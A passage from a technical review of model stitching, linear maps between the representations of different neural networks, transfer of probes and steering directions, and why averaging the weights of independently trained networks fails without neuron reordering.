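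A simpler explanation for the 0% is that, by Gorbett and Jana's description, the mapped vectors went straight to the receiver's output head, skipping its remaining blocks. The map from Qwen's layer 14 targeted Llama's layer 16, halfway up, so even a perfect map would have given the head a vector missing 16 blocks of computation. The natural control is to send Llama's own layer-16 vectors straight to its head, but Gorbett and Jana report no such test. The joined models scored below chance because they produced fragments of rare words instead of answer letters, as one would expect from a head that receives the wrong kind of vector.

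They also report that every map had a residual of about 10⁻¹² and infer that the middle layers matched almost perfectly on the training data. The residual probably measures how precisely the software solved the least-squares equations, which it can do however badly the best map fits. It can't be the error of the fit, because the map had only about 4,000 adjustable numbers for each coordinate of the receiver's vector and had to fit about 1.55 million token pairs. For another pair of models, their curves show a test loss of about 0.87.

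The depth experiment is therefore weak evidence against linear maps between middle layers, because a fair test has to run the receiving model's remaining layers.

### Middle layers with the rest of the receiver running

In *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) fitted affine maps between three pairs of language models. Each map converted the source model's vector for every token at one layer, and the receiving model's remaining layers then predicted the next token. The map was trained to match the receiving model's own vectors, not to predict tokens. They fitted a reverse map at the same time, with a penalty for any failure of the two maps to undo each other.

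The table gives the average loss on web text. A model that considered 50,000 tokens equally likely would have a loss of about 10.8.

| Lower layers → upper layers | Lower model alone | Upper model alone | Joined |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small → GPT-2 medium | 3.07 | 2.77 | 3.08 |
| GPT-2 medium → GPT-2 small | 2.77 | 3.07 | 3.35 |
| Pythia-70M → Pythia-160M | 3.60 | 3.14 | 3.99 |
| Pythia-160M → Pythia-70M | 3.14 | 3.60 | 4.21 |
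| Gemma-2-2B → Gemma-2-9B | 2.52 | 2.36 | 3.28 |
| Gemma-2-9B → Gemma-2-2B | 2.36 | 2.52 | 2.73 |

All the joined models work, and GPT-2 small's lower layers do about as well with GPT-2 medium's upper layers as with their own. This contradicts the idea that middle layers have no linear relation. The two models in each pair differ in size, so they can't have started from the same weights, but they were trained on the same data and use the same tokenizer.

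The joined model was also worse than both of its parents every time, though by only 0.01 in the best case. In the vision experiments, better lower layers sometimes improved the receiver, but here the larger model's lower layers never did. In the worst Gemma pair, the joined model's loss was 3.28 and the receiver's was 2.36, so the joined model assigned the correct next token about 40% of the probability that the receiver did, on a geometric average.

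In *NinaXander*, Kotama, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) joined two less similar models, the transformer Pythia and the recurrent network RWKV. RWKV carries a running summary of the text instead of looking back at every token. They translated between the models with a small trained network instead of a single matrix. The network learned to convert each model's vectors into a shared space and back, while keeping the two models' vectors for the same token close together there. With the first 5 layers of Pythia and the last 27 of RWKV, the joined model answered multiple-choice questions about as well as RWKV alone, but no combination matched Pythia, the better of the two original models. The models were also unusually easy to join because they had the same tokenizer, depth and width, and had trained on the same large collection of text. Predictions became much worse on Wikipedia articles, which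 the translator had not trained on.

A third experiment gave mostly negative results. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (Cárdenas Piepereit, 2026) converted a single middle-layer vector that represented a whole question. The receiving model was given only the prompt "Answer:", and the converted vector replaced its own vector at the last token. The remaining layers then ran, and the receiver generated up to 25 tokens. The experiment tested whether the receiver's representation of this text was closer to the original question than to 19 others.

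| Source → receiver | Right vector found after mapping | Right question after generation | Same, with another question's vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-0.5B → Phi-3-mini | 45% | 23.3% | 0% |
| Qwen2-0.5B → Mistral-7B | 50% | 0% | 3.3% |
| Phi-3-mini → Mistral-7B | 45% | 0% | 3.3% |

The mapped vectors were about equally easy to identify in all three pairs, but they influenced the text as intended in only one. Even in that pair, they did so in just 7 of 30 trials, and the text was usually related to the question but didn't answer it. For example, after receiving a question about the square of 9, Phi-3 wrote about the area of a triangle.

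The map was a nonlinear network, so these failures don't come from restricting it to a matrix. They probably occurred because Cárdenas Piepereit replaced only one vector, which had to represent the whole question. Chen and colleagues converted every token's vector, and a transformer's later layers can use all of them. Cárdenas Piepereit's models were also small, and two of them ran with weights rounded to 4 bits, so the study provides little evidence about current large models.

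### Token embeddings

A language model looks up a vector for each token in a table before its first layer. Many tokens occur in the vocabularies of several models, so these tables already contain paired data. In *Are All Models Multimodal?*, Kielian, Dodhia and colleagues (2026) replaced part of Gemma-3-4B's table with vectors from other models. They fitted a matrix on 80% of the shared tokens, overwrote Gemma's vectors for all the shared tokens and left the rest of Gemma unchanged.

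The vectors' lengths had to be corrected separately. Average lengths in the six models ranged from 1.03 to 80.7. Least squares also tends to make vectors too short, because it predicts small values in directions it can't match. The mapped vectors were about 56% to 68% of the right length. Kielian and colleagues rescaled each one to the average length of Gemma's own vectors, which requires only one number.

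They tested the altered model on PIQA, which asks for the more sensible of two ways to do an everyday task, and HellaSwag, which asks for the best of four endings to a passage. The "Token found" column shows how often a mapped vector was closest to Gemma's own vector for the same token, counting only tokens left out of the fit. All maps in the table include the length correction.

| Donor and map | Token found | PIQA | HellaSwag |
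|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B, unmodified | – | 78.73% | 57.50% |
| Qwen3-4B, least squares | 97.80% | 77.48% | 56.40% |
| Qwen3-4B, Procrustes | 97.59% | 53.86% | 27.95% |
| SmolLM2-1.7B, least squares | 99.08% | 76.82% | 56.70% |
| SmolLM2-1.7B, Procrustes | 98.64% | 51.63% | 26.10% |
| Phi-2, least squares | 97.35% | 74.16% | 49.30% |
| Phi-2, Procrustes | 97.87% | 56.37% | 27.90% |
| Qwen3-4B, random rotation | 0.02% | 49.78% | 25.80% |

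Gemma kept nearly all its accuracy on vectors mapped from Qwen and SmolLM2 with least squares, but did little better than guessing with Procrustes, even though the right token could be identified from the mapped vectors equally often with both methods. Gemma also scored near chance with every map when all vectors were rescaled to length 1, which changed only their lengths and not their directions.

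The failure of Procrustes doesn't mean that the two tables differ by more than a rotation, because Kielian and colleagues fitted the rotation without first subtracting the average vectors, and a rotation can't add a shift. When they followed it with a layer normalization step that centred each vector and added Gemma's average embedding, PIQA accuracy rose from 53.86% to 64.47% for Qwen and from 56.37% to 75.30% for Phi-2. Phi-2's accuracy was higher than with any least-squares map from that donor, but SmolLM2 improved only to 56.26%. They did not try fitting the rotation on centred vectors, which would be the fairer comparison.

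The transplants were also easier than "replacing the vocabulary" suggests. The map had been fitted on 62% to 72% of the tokens in the test questions. Another 12% to 18% were shared tokens left out of the fit, and the rest kept Gemma's own vectors. The tests only compared the probabilities of given answers, so they don't show whether the altered model can write text.

### A speech adapter in a second model

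A language model can also accept input vectors that don't belong to any token. Kielian and colleagues used this to make text models transcribe speech. The encoder of Whisper-Small, an OpenAI speech recognizer, turned each recording into a sequence of vectors. They trained only an adapter, one matrix with a normalization step before and after it, to convert each of these vectors into an input vector for the language model.

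The usual measure is word error rate, the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words in the correct transcript. It can exceed 100% if a model writes many extra words. On clear recordings of people reading books aloud, the adapter for Gemma-2-2B had an error rate of 3.24%.

If the input spaces of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-3-4B are linearly related, a matrix should be able to carry this adapter from the first model to the second. Kielian and colleagues fitted such maps in several ways and tested them with two adapters, the second of which used the encoder of another speech recognizer, Moonshine. The PIQA column shows Gemma-3's results when the same map supplied its token vectors.

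| What the map was fitted on | PIQA | Errors, Whisper adapter | Errors, Moonshine adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared tokens, least squares | 77.15% | 264% | 331% |
| General text | 59.47% | 475% | 491% |
| Whisper adapter's outputs | 52.50% | 3.22% | 75% |
| Moonshine adapter's outputs | 51.90% | 67% | 4.29% |
| Both adapters' outputs | 51.96% | 3.09% | 4.27% |

Each map works for what it was fitted on and little else. Across four ordered pairs of language models, 113 combinations using maps fitted without audio produced 628,167 transcripts, and every one had an error rate of at least 50%. Adding random noise to the text vectors during training didn't help.

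This is probably because the adapter's outputs lie far from the token vectors. In Gemma-2's input space, a typical token has a cosine similarity of 0.63 to the nearest other token. For a typical speech vector, the similarity to the nearest token is only 0.12 to 0.14. The two kinds of vector also vary along different directions. The 64 directions with the most token data contain 28% of the tokens' squared length but only 5% to 7% of the speech vectors'. A map fitted on tokens therefore has little training data along the directions that matter for speech.

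The 3.22% is weaker evidence for related input spaces than it looks. Kielian and colleagues trained the successful map on recordings and transcripts, backpropagating the error through Gemma-3. An adapter trained directly for Gemma-3 with the same data and objective reaches 2.98%. Like a task-trained stitch, the map may have learned to produce whatever vectors Gemma-3 can transcribe, as Kielian and colleagues acknowledge.

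### Concept directions and features

A linear map that fails to convert a whole representation may still convert the part someone needs. Researchers often look for a single direction that stands for a concept. To find one for positive sentiment, they can average a model's vectors for positive reviews and subtract the average for negative reviews. A probe then detects the concept in a new vector by taking the vector's dot product with that direction. Steering adds the direction to the model's vectors as the model runs, to make the concept more prominent in the output.

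Probes and steering directions need different maps. Suppose the map from source to receiver doubles the first coordinate, so that (*a*₁, *a*₂) becomes (2*a*₁, *a*₂). Steering the source by (1, 1) then corresponds to steering the receiver by (2, 1). But a probe that computes *a*₁ + *a*₂ in the source needs weights (0.5, 1) in the receiver to give the same score. In general, if *M* maps column vectors from source to receiver and *N* maps them back, a steering direction *d* becomes *Md* and a probe *w* becomes *N*ᵀ*w*, and these two rules agree when *M* is a rotation.

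Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, applied both rules to middle layers of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B. They fitted the maps on Wikipedia sentences and moved directions for truthfulness and sentiment. The carried probes kept 81% to 91% of the above-chance performance of the receiver's own probes. The steering directions kept 44% to 93% of the effect, a smaller share than the corresponding probe in 11 of 12 cases, but nine of the 12 were inconclusive by criteria they had set in advance. The receiver's own probes were also nearly perfect, so a carried probe could lose much of its separation between the classes before its score fell far.

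The maps were far from perfect, with an *R*² of 0.48 to 0.70 on new Wikipedia text and 0.13 to 0.47 on the texts about truthfulness and sentiment. A probe can still work despite these errors because it uses only one direction out of several thousand.

Chen and colleagues moved thousands of features at once by moving sparse autoencoders, networks that express a representation as a combination of a few features from a large set. They converted the receiver's vector to the source's space, applied the source's autoencoder and converted the result back. The moved autoencoders were clearly worse than ones trained on the receiver, but starting training from them saved 30% to 50% of the computation for the Pythia pair.

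Some features transferred better than others. Between the two GPT-2 models, features that respond to sentence structure, such as the last comma in a list, transferred fairly consistently. Features that respond to a topic mostly transferred either well or badly. Steering a Gemma model to answer in another language gave similarly split results. The carried direction worked almost as well as the receiver's own for some languages and hardly at all for others.

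Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, asked whether a rotation is enough. For each word, they computed the direction at a given layer that most increases the model's tendency to produce that word, at the current position or later. They did this by averaging, over many texts, how small changes at that layer affect the final layer. For each of 56 ordered pairs of models from different families, they fitted a rotation on 6,000 words and tested it on 300 others. For each test word, they steered the receiving model with the rotated direction, recorded how the probabilities of 2,499 other words changed, and compared these changes with those caused by the receiving model's own direction.

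| Map | Rank correlation, middle layer | Rank correlation, late layer |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| Ridge regression | 0.85 | 0.78 |
| Ridge regression between output heads only | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| Rotation fitted on shuffled words | 0 or below | 0 or below |

The rotation thus achieved 92% of the correlation of the best linear map, which is not the same as 92% of the effect of the receiver's own directions. When Murphy and Brostow moved directions between language models and image classifiers, the rotation kept about 84% of what ridge regression achieved, but only 20% to 23% of the effect of the receiver's own directions.

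Murphy and Brostow offer a partial explanation. Most transformers rescale the running vector to a fixed length before each block processes it. Rotating the vector doesn't interfere with this step, but stretching it along one axis does. The function each model computes therefore fixes its angles. They leave open why two separately trained models should have similar angles.

Their directions are also especially favourable cases, since each is defined by its effect on one output word. Mapping only the output heads already gave a correlation of 0.68. But including the layers in between improved the result, which shows that those layers are similar too. This is better evidence about middle layers than Gorbett and Jana's 0%, because the receiver's remaining layers ran.

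### Fitted inputs and whole spaces

When people say that a matrix translates between two models, they may mean that it works for inputs like those used to fit it, or that it relates the two spaces as a whole. Most of the evidence supports only the first, weaker claim.

Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*, measured the difference by changing only the text used for the fit. They carried three kinds of direction among 11 models from five families, with 1 to 72 billion parameters. One makes a model refuse requests, one separates positive from negative film reviews, and one separates correct from incorrect answers. They used the correctness direction to answer multiple-choice questions from ARC and TruthfulQA. The table covers the directions for correctness and sentiment. For ARC and TruthfulQA, it shows the improvement from the carried direction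 as a share of the improvement from the receiving model's own direction. A negative number means that the carried direction did worse than using no direction.

| Map fitted on | ARC | TruthfulQA | Sentiment accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| School maths problems only | −66% | 15% | 57.5% |
| Ordinary questions from nine fields | 16% | 77% | 81.7% |
| The same, plus similar prompts from other datasets | 73% | 82% | 88.6% |
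| The same, plus unlabelled prompts from the task | 88% | 98% | 89.6% |
| Receiver's own direction | 100% | 100% | 89.5% |

The map did poorly on ARC even though the nine fields included 600 ARC questions. The fitting data contained only questions, while the direction for correctness applies to a question followed by a possible answer.

The shrinkage in ridge regression explains how this happens. Let the rows of *X* and *Y* be the centred vectors of the source and the receiver for the fitting texts, and suppose that an exact linear relation *Y* = *XM* holds. The ridge formula then gives the map

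*W* = *SM*, where *S* = (*X*ᵀ*X* + λ*I*)⁻¹*X*ᵀ*X*

A direction *d*, written as a row, becomes *dW* = (*dS*)*M*. The true matrix *M* is still there, but *S* has first shrunk every part of *d* along which the fitting texts hardly vary. Armstrong and colleagues call the share that survives the coverage score:

*c* = ‖*dS*‖ / ‖*d*‖

If *S* keeps 99% of the first entry and 9% of the second, as in the earlier ridge example, it maps *d* = (3, 4) to about (2.97, 0.36). Then *c* is 0.60, and the carried direction has lost most of its larger component. Computing *c* requires only the source's vectors, without labels. Across more than 16,000 runs, *c* tracked how well the carried directions worked.

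Poor coverage could also explain why Gorbett and Jana's classifiers lost accuracy when the maps were fitted on Wikipedia text and film reviews instead of the task's own texts. Accuracy on news topics was 71% to 86%, compared with 92% to 93% for the receiver's own vectors, and they conclude that the relation is largely independent of the task. But on question types, accuracy fell from about 96% to between 58% and 66%. Adding 128 examples from the task raised it to between 81% and 87%.

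If coverage is the only problem, one matrix relates the two spaces, but the fitting data did not determine it. Alternatively, different kinds of input might need different matrices. One way to test this is to fit a single map on both kinds and see whether it does as well as two separate maps. The speech experiment passed this test, with a single map giving error rates of 3.09% and 4.27% for the two adapters. Kielian and colleagues conclude that the limit was coverage, not the capacity of a linear map.

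This result is less informative than it seems, because one large matrix can combine two unrelated maps. The Whisper adapter's outputs span at most 769 of the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma-2's input space, and the Moonshine adapter's outputs span at most 417. If the two sets of directions don't overlap, a matrix can map each set in any linear way, regardless of how it maps the other.

A better test uses a kind of input left out of the fit. Kielian and colleagues had trained another adapter for each speech encoder with a different training algorithm. Fitting the map on both original adapters didn't help with these new ones. The error rate on the new Moonshine adapter was 12.78%, compared with 6.54% for the map fitted on the original Moonshine adapter alone, and the rate on the new Whisper adapter stayed at about 40%. Armstrong and colleagues' results are more encouraging, since prompts from other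 datasets provided most of the missing coverage. However, like the test prompts, those prompts were questions with answers attached or reviews to judge.

The coverage score can help separate the two explanations for a given pair of models. A low score means the map needs more varied text before its failure is evidence about the models. If the score is high and the carried direction still fails, the two models probably don't correspond linearly on those inputs.

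## Why averaging the weights of unrelated networks fails

The methods so far translate the vectors that pass between two networks and leave both networks' weights unchanged. Merging combines the weights, usually by averaging each weight of one network with the weight in the same position in the other. The result is a single network that takes no more compute to run than either original. If the two networks were trained from separate random starts, the merged network usually performs much worse than both. This can happen even when the two networks compute exactly the same function, so it doesn't prove that they have nothing in common inside.

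### A network and its reordered copy

Network A takes one number *x*, passes it to two hidden neurons with ReLU and returns one number. Its hidden weights are (1, −1) and its output weights are (1, 2), so

*f*(*x*) = 1 × ReLU(*x*) + 2 × ReLU(−*x*)

For *x* = 3, network A's hidden vector is (3, 0) and its output is 3. For *x* = −3, the hidden vector is (0, 3) and the output is 6. Network B is A with its neurons swapped, so it computes the same function with hidden weights (−1, 1) and output weights (2, 1).

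The average of the two networks has hidden weights (0, 0) and output weights (1.5, 1.5). Its hidden neurons always output 0, so the network outputs 0 for every input.

These two networks are perfectly compatible under a permutation, even though averaging their weights gives a useless network. The translator is a matrix that swaps the two entries of a hidden vector. It turns A's hidden vector for *x* = 3, which is (3, 0), into B's, which is (0, 3). B's output weights then give 0 × 2 + 3 × 1 = 3, and the joined network is also correct for every other input.

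### The loss barrier

Let θ stand for all of A's weights and θ′ for all of B's. The points on the straight line between them are (1 − λ)θ + λθ′, where λ runs from 0 to 1. If *L* is the loss, then

barrier = (highest *L*((1 − λ)θ + λθ′) over all λ) − ½(*L*(θ) + *L*(θ′))

The loss in the example is the average squared error on the inputs 3 and −3. Both endpoints have a loss of 0. A quarter of the way along the line, the outputs are 1.875 and 2.625 instead of 3 and 6, and the loss is about 6.3. At the midpoint the loss reaches (9 + 36)/2 = 22.5, which is the barrier.

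Two networks are linearly mode connected if the barrier between them is close to zero, which means every mixture of their weights works about as well as the originals. A "mode" here is a solution that training has reached.

### Copies that split after early training

In *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019) trained a network for a while, made two copies, and finished training each copy on the same images in a different order. They then measured the barrier in classification error between the two copies, ignoring barriers below 2 percentage points.

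When the copies split before any training, only the smallest network, a classifier of handwritten digits, passed the test. For all the larger networks, weights between those of the two copies did no better than guessing, even though both copies started from identical weights. Copies that split a little later stayed connected. The table shows how much training each network needed before the split.

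| Network | Images | Training before the split |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | CIFAR-10 | 1.5% |
| ResNet-20 | CIFAR-10 | 3% |
| Inception-v3 | ImageNet | 16% |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 20% |

When Frankle and colleagues gave the copies of VGG-16 and ResNet-20 a full training run after the split, the barriers were the same, so the result isn't due to copies that split later having less time to drift apart. Early training probably determines which neuron does which job, so these copies keep corresponding neurons in the same positions.

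They did not test networks trained from separate random starts. They cite earlier studies in which curved paths of low loss connected such networks but straight paths did not.

Fine-tuned models split much later, after all of pretraining. *Model soups* (2022) found that averaging the weights of several fine-tuned models often gives a better model than the best of them, with no extra computation when the model runs. Developers mostly merge language models in this setting. *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models* (2025) considers only checkpoints fine-tuned from a common base, because models with different bases need their neurons aligned first.

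### Reordering neurons before averaging

In the example, swapping B's neurons back before averaging would solve the problem. Entezari, Sedghi and colleagues conjectured in *The Role of Permutation Invariance in Linear Mode Connectivity of Neural Networks* (2021) that a suitable reordering would remove the barrier between most networks trained on the same task from separate starts. The formal version, which *REPAIR* (2022) restates, applies only to sufficiently wide networks.

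The first evidence was indirect. A statistical test found no difference between the barriers of separately trained networks and those of randomly reordered copies of one network. But Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022), in *Git Re-Basin*, object that the test could come out the same way even if no reordering removed the barriers between separately trained networks. They developed methods that find a reordering. The fastest, weight matching, assumes that neurons with similar incoming and outgoing weights do the same job:

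1. Start with B's neurons in their original order.
2. Pick a hidden layer and leave the order of the other layers fixed. Score every pair of one neuron from A and one from B by adding the dot product of their incoming weights to the dot product of their outgoing weights.
3. Find the one-to-one pairing with the highest total score, and reorder B's layer to match. Standard algorithms solve this step exactly.
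4. Move on to another layer, and continue until no layer changes.

These are the scores for the example. Each neuron's incoming and outgoing weights are in brackets.

| | B's first neuron (−1, 2) | B's second neuron (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| A's first neuron (1, 1) | 1 | 2 |
| A's second neuron (−1, 2) | 5 | 1 |

Keeping B's order gives a total of 1 + 1 = 2, while swapping gives 2 + 5 = 7. After the swap, B's weights are identical to A's, so the average of the two is also identical to A's.

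Deep networks are harder to align because reordering the units in one layer changes the incoming weights of the next. The units of a ResNet-50 can be ordered in about 10⁵⁵¹⁰⁹ ways. Ainsworth and colleagues prove that for networks with two or more hidden layers, finding the best order is NP-hard, and no efficient algorithm can guarantee even a roughly optimal one unless P = NP. Weight matching may therefore settle on a mediocre order, but it takes seconds to minutes and needs no data.

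They also tried activation matching, which is least squares with the matrix restricted to permutations, and a much slower method that trains the permutation to lower the merged network's loss. On handwritten digits, all three methods removed the barrier between networks trained from different initializations. On CIFAR-10, weight matching removed it for very wide ResNets. On ImageNet, the barrier between two ResNet-50s fell by 67%.

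Weight matching left a barrier between networks of ordinary width. *Do We Really Need Permutations?* (Ito, Yamada and colleagues, 2025) reports that ResNet-20 had to be 32 times its usual width, and VGG-16 four times, to avoid this barrier. *Analyzing the Role of Permutation Invariance in Linear Mode Connectivity* (Zhan, Li and Wu) shows that in networks with a single hidden layer, the barrier after reordering falls, rises and then falls again as width grows.

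Either the search missed a good order in the narrower networks or none exists. There are too many orders to check them all, but Godfrey and colleagues' stitching results suggest that none exists, because arbitrary matrices did better than permutations and scalings. Ainsworth and colleagues suspect that the activations of separately trained networks are linearly related, and that the relation becomes a permutation only as width grows without limit.

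Averaging imperfectly matched neurons also weakens their signal. If two matched neurons each have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.4, their average has a variance of only 0.7, and this drop in variance builds up from layer to layer. *REPAIR* corrects this by renormalizing the activations after merging.

These results concern pairs of networks. *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* (2024) points out that a network may need a different neuron order for each partner, and the evidence does not show that one order works with all of them. In the paper's experiments mixing three networks, the barriers shrank as the networks got wider. In *Model Merging*, Crisostomi (2026) describes a method that aligns a whole group of networks to one shared set of coordinates before averaging.

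### Rotating a transformer before averaging

Transformers have symmetries beyond the reordering of neurons, such as rotations of the residual stream. Theus and colleagues used these symmetries to merge transformers trained from different initializations. For each pair of models, they looked for one rotation of the whole residual stream, an order for the neurons in each feed-forward layer (the part of a block that processes each token separately), and a matching of the attention heads (the parts that combine information from different tokens).

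They began with a form of weight matching, using the Procrustes formula for the rotation. They then adjusted the rotation and the orders to lower the loss of mixtures that contained 40% to 60% of each model. This step needs training data, but it can't change what either model computes on its own, because every transformation it can apply is an exact symmetry.

The table gives the loss barriers for small vision transformers and a small, six-layer GPT-2-style model trained on books.

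| Alignment | Vision, CIFAR-10 | Vision, CIFAR-100 | Language |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.69 | 2.46 | 4.35 |
| Activation matching | 1.27 | 2.11 | 4.04 |
| Weight matching | 0.36 | 0.69 | 1.57 |
| Learned, permutations only | 0.45 | 0.53 | 1.58 |
| Learned, with a rotation | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.41 |

The barrier disappeared for the vision models but not for the language models. A barrier of 0.41 means that, at the worst point on the line, the probability the merged model assigns to the correct next token is about 66% of what the original models assign, on a geometric average. Without alignment, this ratio is about 1%.

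The second step hardly changed the neuron orders or the matching of heads. Nearly all the improvement came from adjusting the rotation. This is good evidence of a linear relation between independently initialized transformers, because a single rotation had to align the residual stream at every layer. However, the models were much smaller than current language models, and both models in each pair had the same training data.

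### What happens inside an averaged layer

To see why some averages work, let *h* be A's vector at some layer and *W* the weights that come next, and let *h*′ and *W*′ be the same for B. Suppose that the merged network has worked perfectly up to this point, so that its vector is the average of *h* and *h*′. Its next step is

½(*W* + *W*′) × ½(*h* + *h*′) = ¼(*Wh* + *W*′*h*′ + *Wh*′ + *W*′*h*)

The terms *Wh* and *W*′*h*′ are what the two networks would compute on their own. The cross terms *Wh*′ and *W*′*h* apply each network's weights to the other's vector without translation. In the example with *x* = 3, the output weights give *Wh* = *W*′*h*′ = 3, but both cross terms are 6.

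*Going Beyond Linear Mode Connectivity* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2023) found that in linearly connected networks, the sum of the cross terms nearly equals the sum of the other two terms. The right-hand side is then approximately ½(*Wh* + *W*′*h*′), the average of the two networks' results. The ReLU that follows must also preserve this average, which it does if matching neurons are active for the same inputs. The example fails at this step too. For *x* = 3, the hidden neurons receive (3, −3) in A and (−3, 3) in B, so their average is (0, 0) and ReLU outputs (0, 0).

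If both conditions hold at every layer, each representation in the merged network is the average of the two networks' representations. Zhou and colleagues call this layerwise linear feature connectivity, and their definition allows a scaling factor at each layer. They found it in nearly all layers of image classifiers that were linearly connected. Some of these were copies of one network that had split after a few epochs (passes through the training data), and others were separately trained networks whose neurons had been reordered. It did not hold for separately trained networks without reordering.

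This also explains why matching neurons helps. The condition on the cross terms is equivalent to

(*W* − *W*′)(*h* − *h*′) = 0

Weight matching makes the first factor small, and activation matching makes the second factor small.

Zhou and colleagues also joined the lower layers of one such network to the upper layers of the other without a fitted layer in between, and the combined network worked. The ability to average two networks' weights therefore goes together with compatibility that needs no fitted layer. For networks trained from separate starts, reordering the neurons creates that compatibility by putting both networks into the same coordinates.

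### Merging without shared coordinates

An average can also work if the cross terms vanish. This happens if both networks in the example have four hidden neurons, but A uses only the first two and B only the last two. A then has hidden weights (1, −1, 0, 0) and output weights (1, 2, 0, 0), while B has (0, 0, −1, 1) and (0, 0, 2, 1). The average outputs 1.5 for *x* = 3 and 3 for *x* = −3. These are half the right answers, so doubling the output corrects them. The two networks still have no raw compatibility, because B's output weights turn A's hidden vector (3, 0, 0, 0) into 0.

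Ito and colleagues averaged the weights of very wide image classifiers trained from separate initializations, without reordering the neurons. The merged network's accuracy was 1.3 percentage points below the originals' for VGG-11 at 16 times its usual width and 2.7 points below for ResNet-20 at 32 times. Randomly shuffling the neurons before merging did not increase these drops. Weight matching, if anything, did worse at these widths, with drops of 7.0 and 5.1 points.

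In these networks, each network's weights map the other's vectors to nearly zero. The merged network therefore runs both computations side by side, and its output is close to that of an ensemble of the two. As in the four-neuron example, the output shrinks, by a factor that grows with depth. The shrinkage doesn't change which class scores highest, but it raises the loss, so the barrier is close to zero only after rescaling the scores. With weaker weight decay, the weights respond to more directions, so the two computations interfere and merging fails.

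Ito, Chijiwa and Kumagai (2026), in *Permutation-Based Pre-trained Model Merging via Reciprocal Orthogonality*, later produced the same effect with much less width. ("Pre-trained" here refers to small image classifiers.) They looked for an order of B's neurons that minimises the average of

‖*Wh*′‖² + ‖*W*′*h*‖²

so that each network's weights respond as little as possible to the other's vectors. The problem splits into a separate search for each layer. The table shows the accuracy of the averaged networks, all from separate starts.

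| Network and data | Originals | No reordering | Weight matching | New method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, Fashion-MNIST | 87.9% | 72.5% | 82.9% | 85.1% |
| VGG-11, normal width, CIFAR-10 | 86.7% | 60.9% | 80.4% | 87.0% |
| ResNet-20, 16 times as wide, CIFAR-10 | 91.9% | 82.8% | 85.3% | 92.0% |
| VGG-11, twice as wide, CIFAR-100 | 65.6% | 37.9% | 54.2% | 64.6% |
| ResNet-20, 32 times as wide, CIFAR-100 | 74.5% | 61.4% | 61.4% | 73.2% |

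Separately trained networks can therefore be merged after only reordering their neurons, in one case at normal width. But this is not evidence that they represent images alike, because the new method makes each network's vectors as unusable as possible by the other, whereas a translator makes them usable.

In a second experiment, Ito and colleagues trained one ResNet-20 on five of the CIFAR-10 classes and another on the other five, and gave both the same five output labels. They reordered the neurons with the new method and added the weights instead of averaging them, which keeps the output from shrinking. The merged network classified 83.3% of images from all ten classes correctly, compared with 79.5% for averaging the two networks' scores. Reordering the neurons by weight matching, which is meant to pair neurons with the same function, gave worse results than not reordering them.

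### Why a failed merge doesn't rule out a linear map

A stitched network needs a linear map at only one layer, and the remaining layers keep their original coordinates. Averaging combines all the weights, so the two networks' coordinates have to match at every layer, and small mismatches accumulate. If each of 20 layers preserved 95% of the signal, only 36% would reach the output.

The weights also can't absorb most matrices. Suppose a matrix *M* turns B's hidden vectors into A's. Putting B into A's coordinates before averaging means building *M* into B's weights. The weights after the hidden layer can undo *M*, but *M* itself has to go into the weights before the ReLU, and only permutations and positive scalings can move across a ReLU without changing what B computes. A stitched network can use any matrix because it keeps *M* in a separate layer.

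Two networks could be related by a perfect linear map at every layer even if no reordering of their neurons makes the average of their weights work. Theus and colleagues could use a rotation to align transformers because the weights around a transformer's residual stream, unlike those around a ReLU layer, can absorb a rotation without changing the network's output.

Averaging is also undefined when the networks' hidden sizes or layer arrangements differ (*Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*, 2026). By contrast, Chen and colleagues used fitted rectangular matrices to join language models of different widths and depths, such as GPT-2 small and medium. Expanding the narrower model partly solves the problem for transformers that differ only in width. Theus and colleagues expanded a vision transformer's vectors from 256 to 512 dimensions without changing its function, then mixed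 its weights with those of a wider model. The loss still rose noticeably for mixtures close to the smaller model.

A failed average shows that two networks lack raw compatibility. If they produced similar vectors for the same inputs, and each layer's weights handled the other network's vectors as well as its own, the cross terms would match the direct terms and the average would work. Csiszárik and colleagues found the same lack of compatibility when they joined ResNet-20s without a map, but a fitted matrix made the networks work together at most layers. Weight matching can merge ResNet-20s only at 32 times their normal width.

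## What a shared ancestor adds once a map is allowed

If a common ancestor only gives two networks similar coordinates, fitting a map should remove that advantage. Related pairs would do better than unrelated pairs before the map is fitted, and no better afterward. If related pairs still do better with the same kind of map and the same amount of paired data, they share something that the map can't supply.

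A clean test would take networks with the same architecture, training data and tokenizer, some with a shared ancestor and some without, and fit the same kind of map to every pair. Every experiment in this section varies ancestry, but none meets all of these conditions, and usually something else varies too.

### Three encoders built on BERT

Jha and colleagues also scored their 20 combinations of text-embedding models without any translation. The table shows the lowest and highest top-1 accuracy for the six combinations in which both models build on BERT and for the 14 in which the backbones differ.

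| Test | Same backbone | Different backbones |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia passages, no translation | 0.99–1.00 | 0.00 |
| Wikipedia passages, vec2vec | 0.99–1.00 | 0.82–1.00 |
| Medical records, no translation | 0.59–1.00 | 0.00 |
| Medical records, vec2vec | 0.46–1.00 | 0.01–0.60 |

For Wikipedia passages, the average cosine similarity between a text's two untranslated vectors was only 0.38 to 0.68 for the related models, but that was enough to pick out the right text.

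"Same backbone" could mean only the same architecture, so the starting weights need checking. According to *Text Embeddings by Weakly-Supervised Contrastive Pre-training* (2022), the base-sized E5 started from the published checkpoint bert-base-uncased. *Recent advances in text embedding* (2024) lists the same checkpoint as the backbone of the base-sized GTE. The starting weights of the third model, Stella, are less certain because its developer's page, *stella base zh* (2023), lists them for the first Chinese versions but not for the English one.

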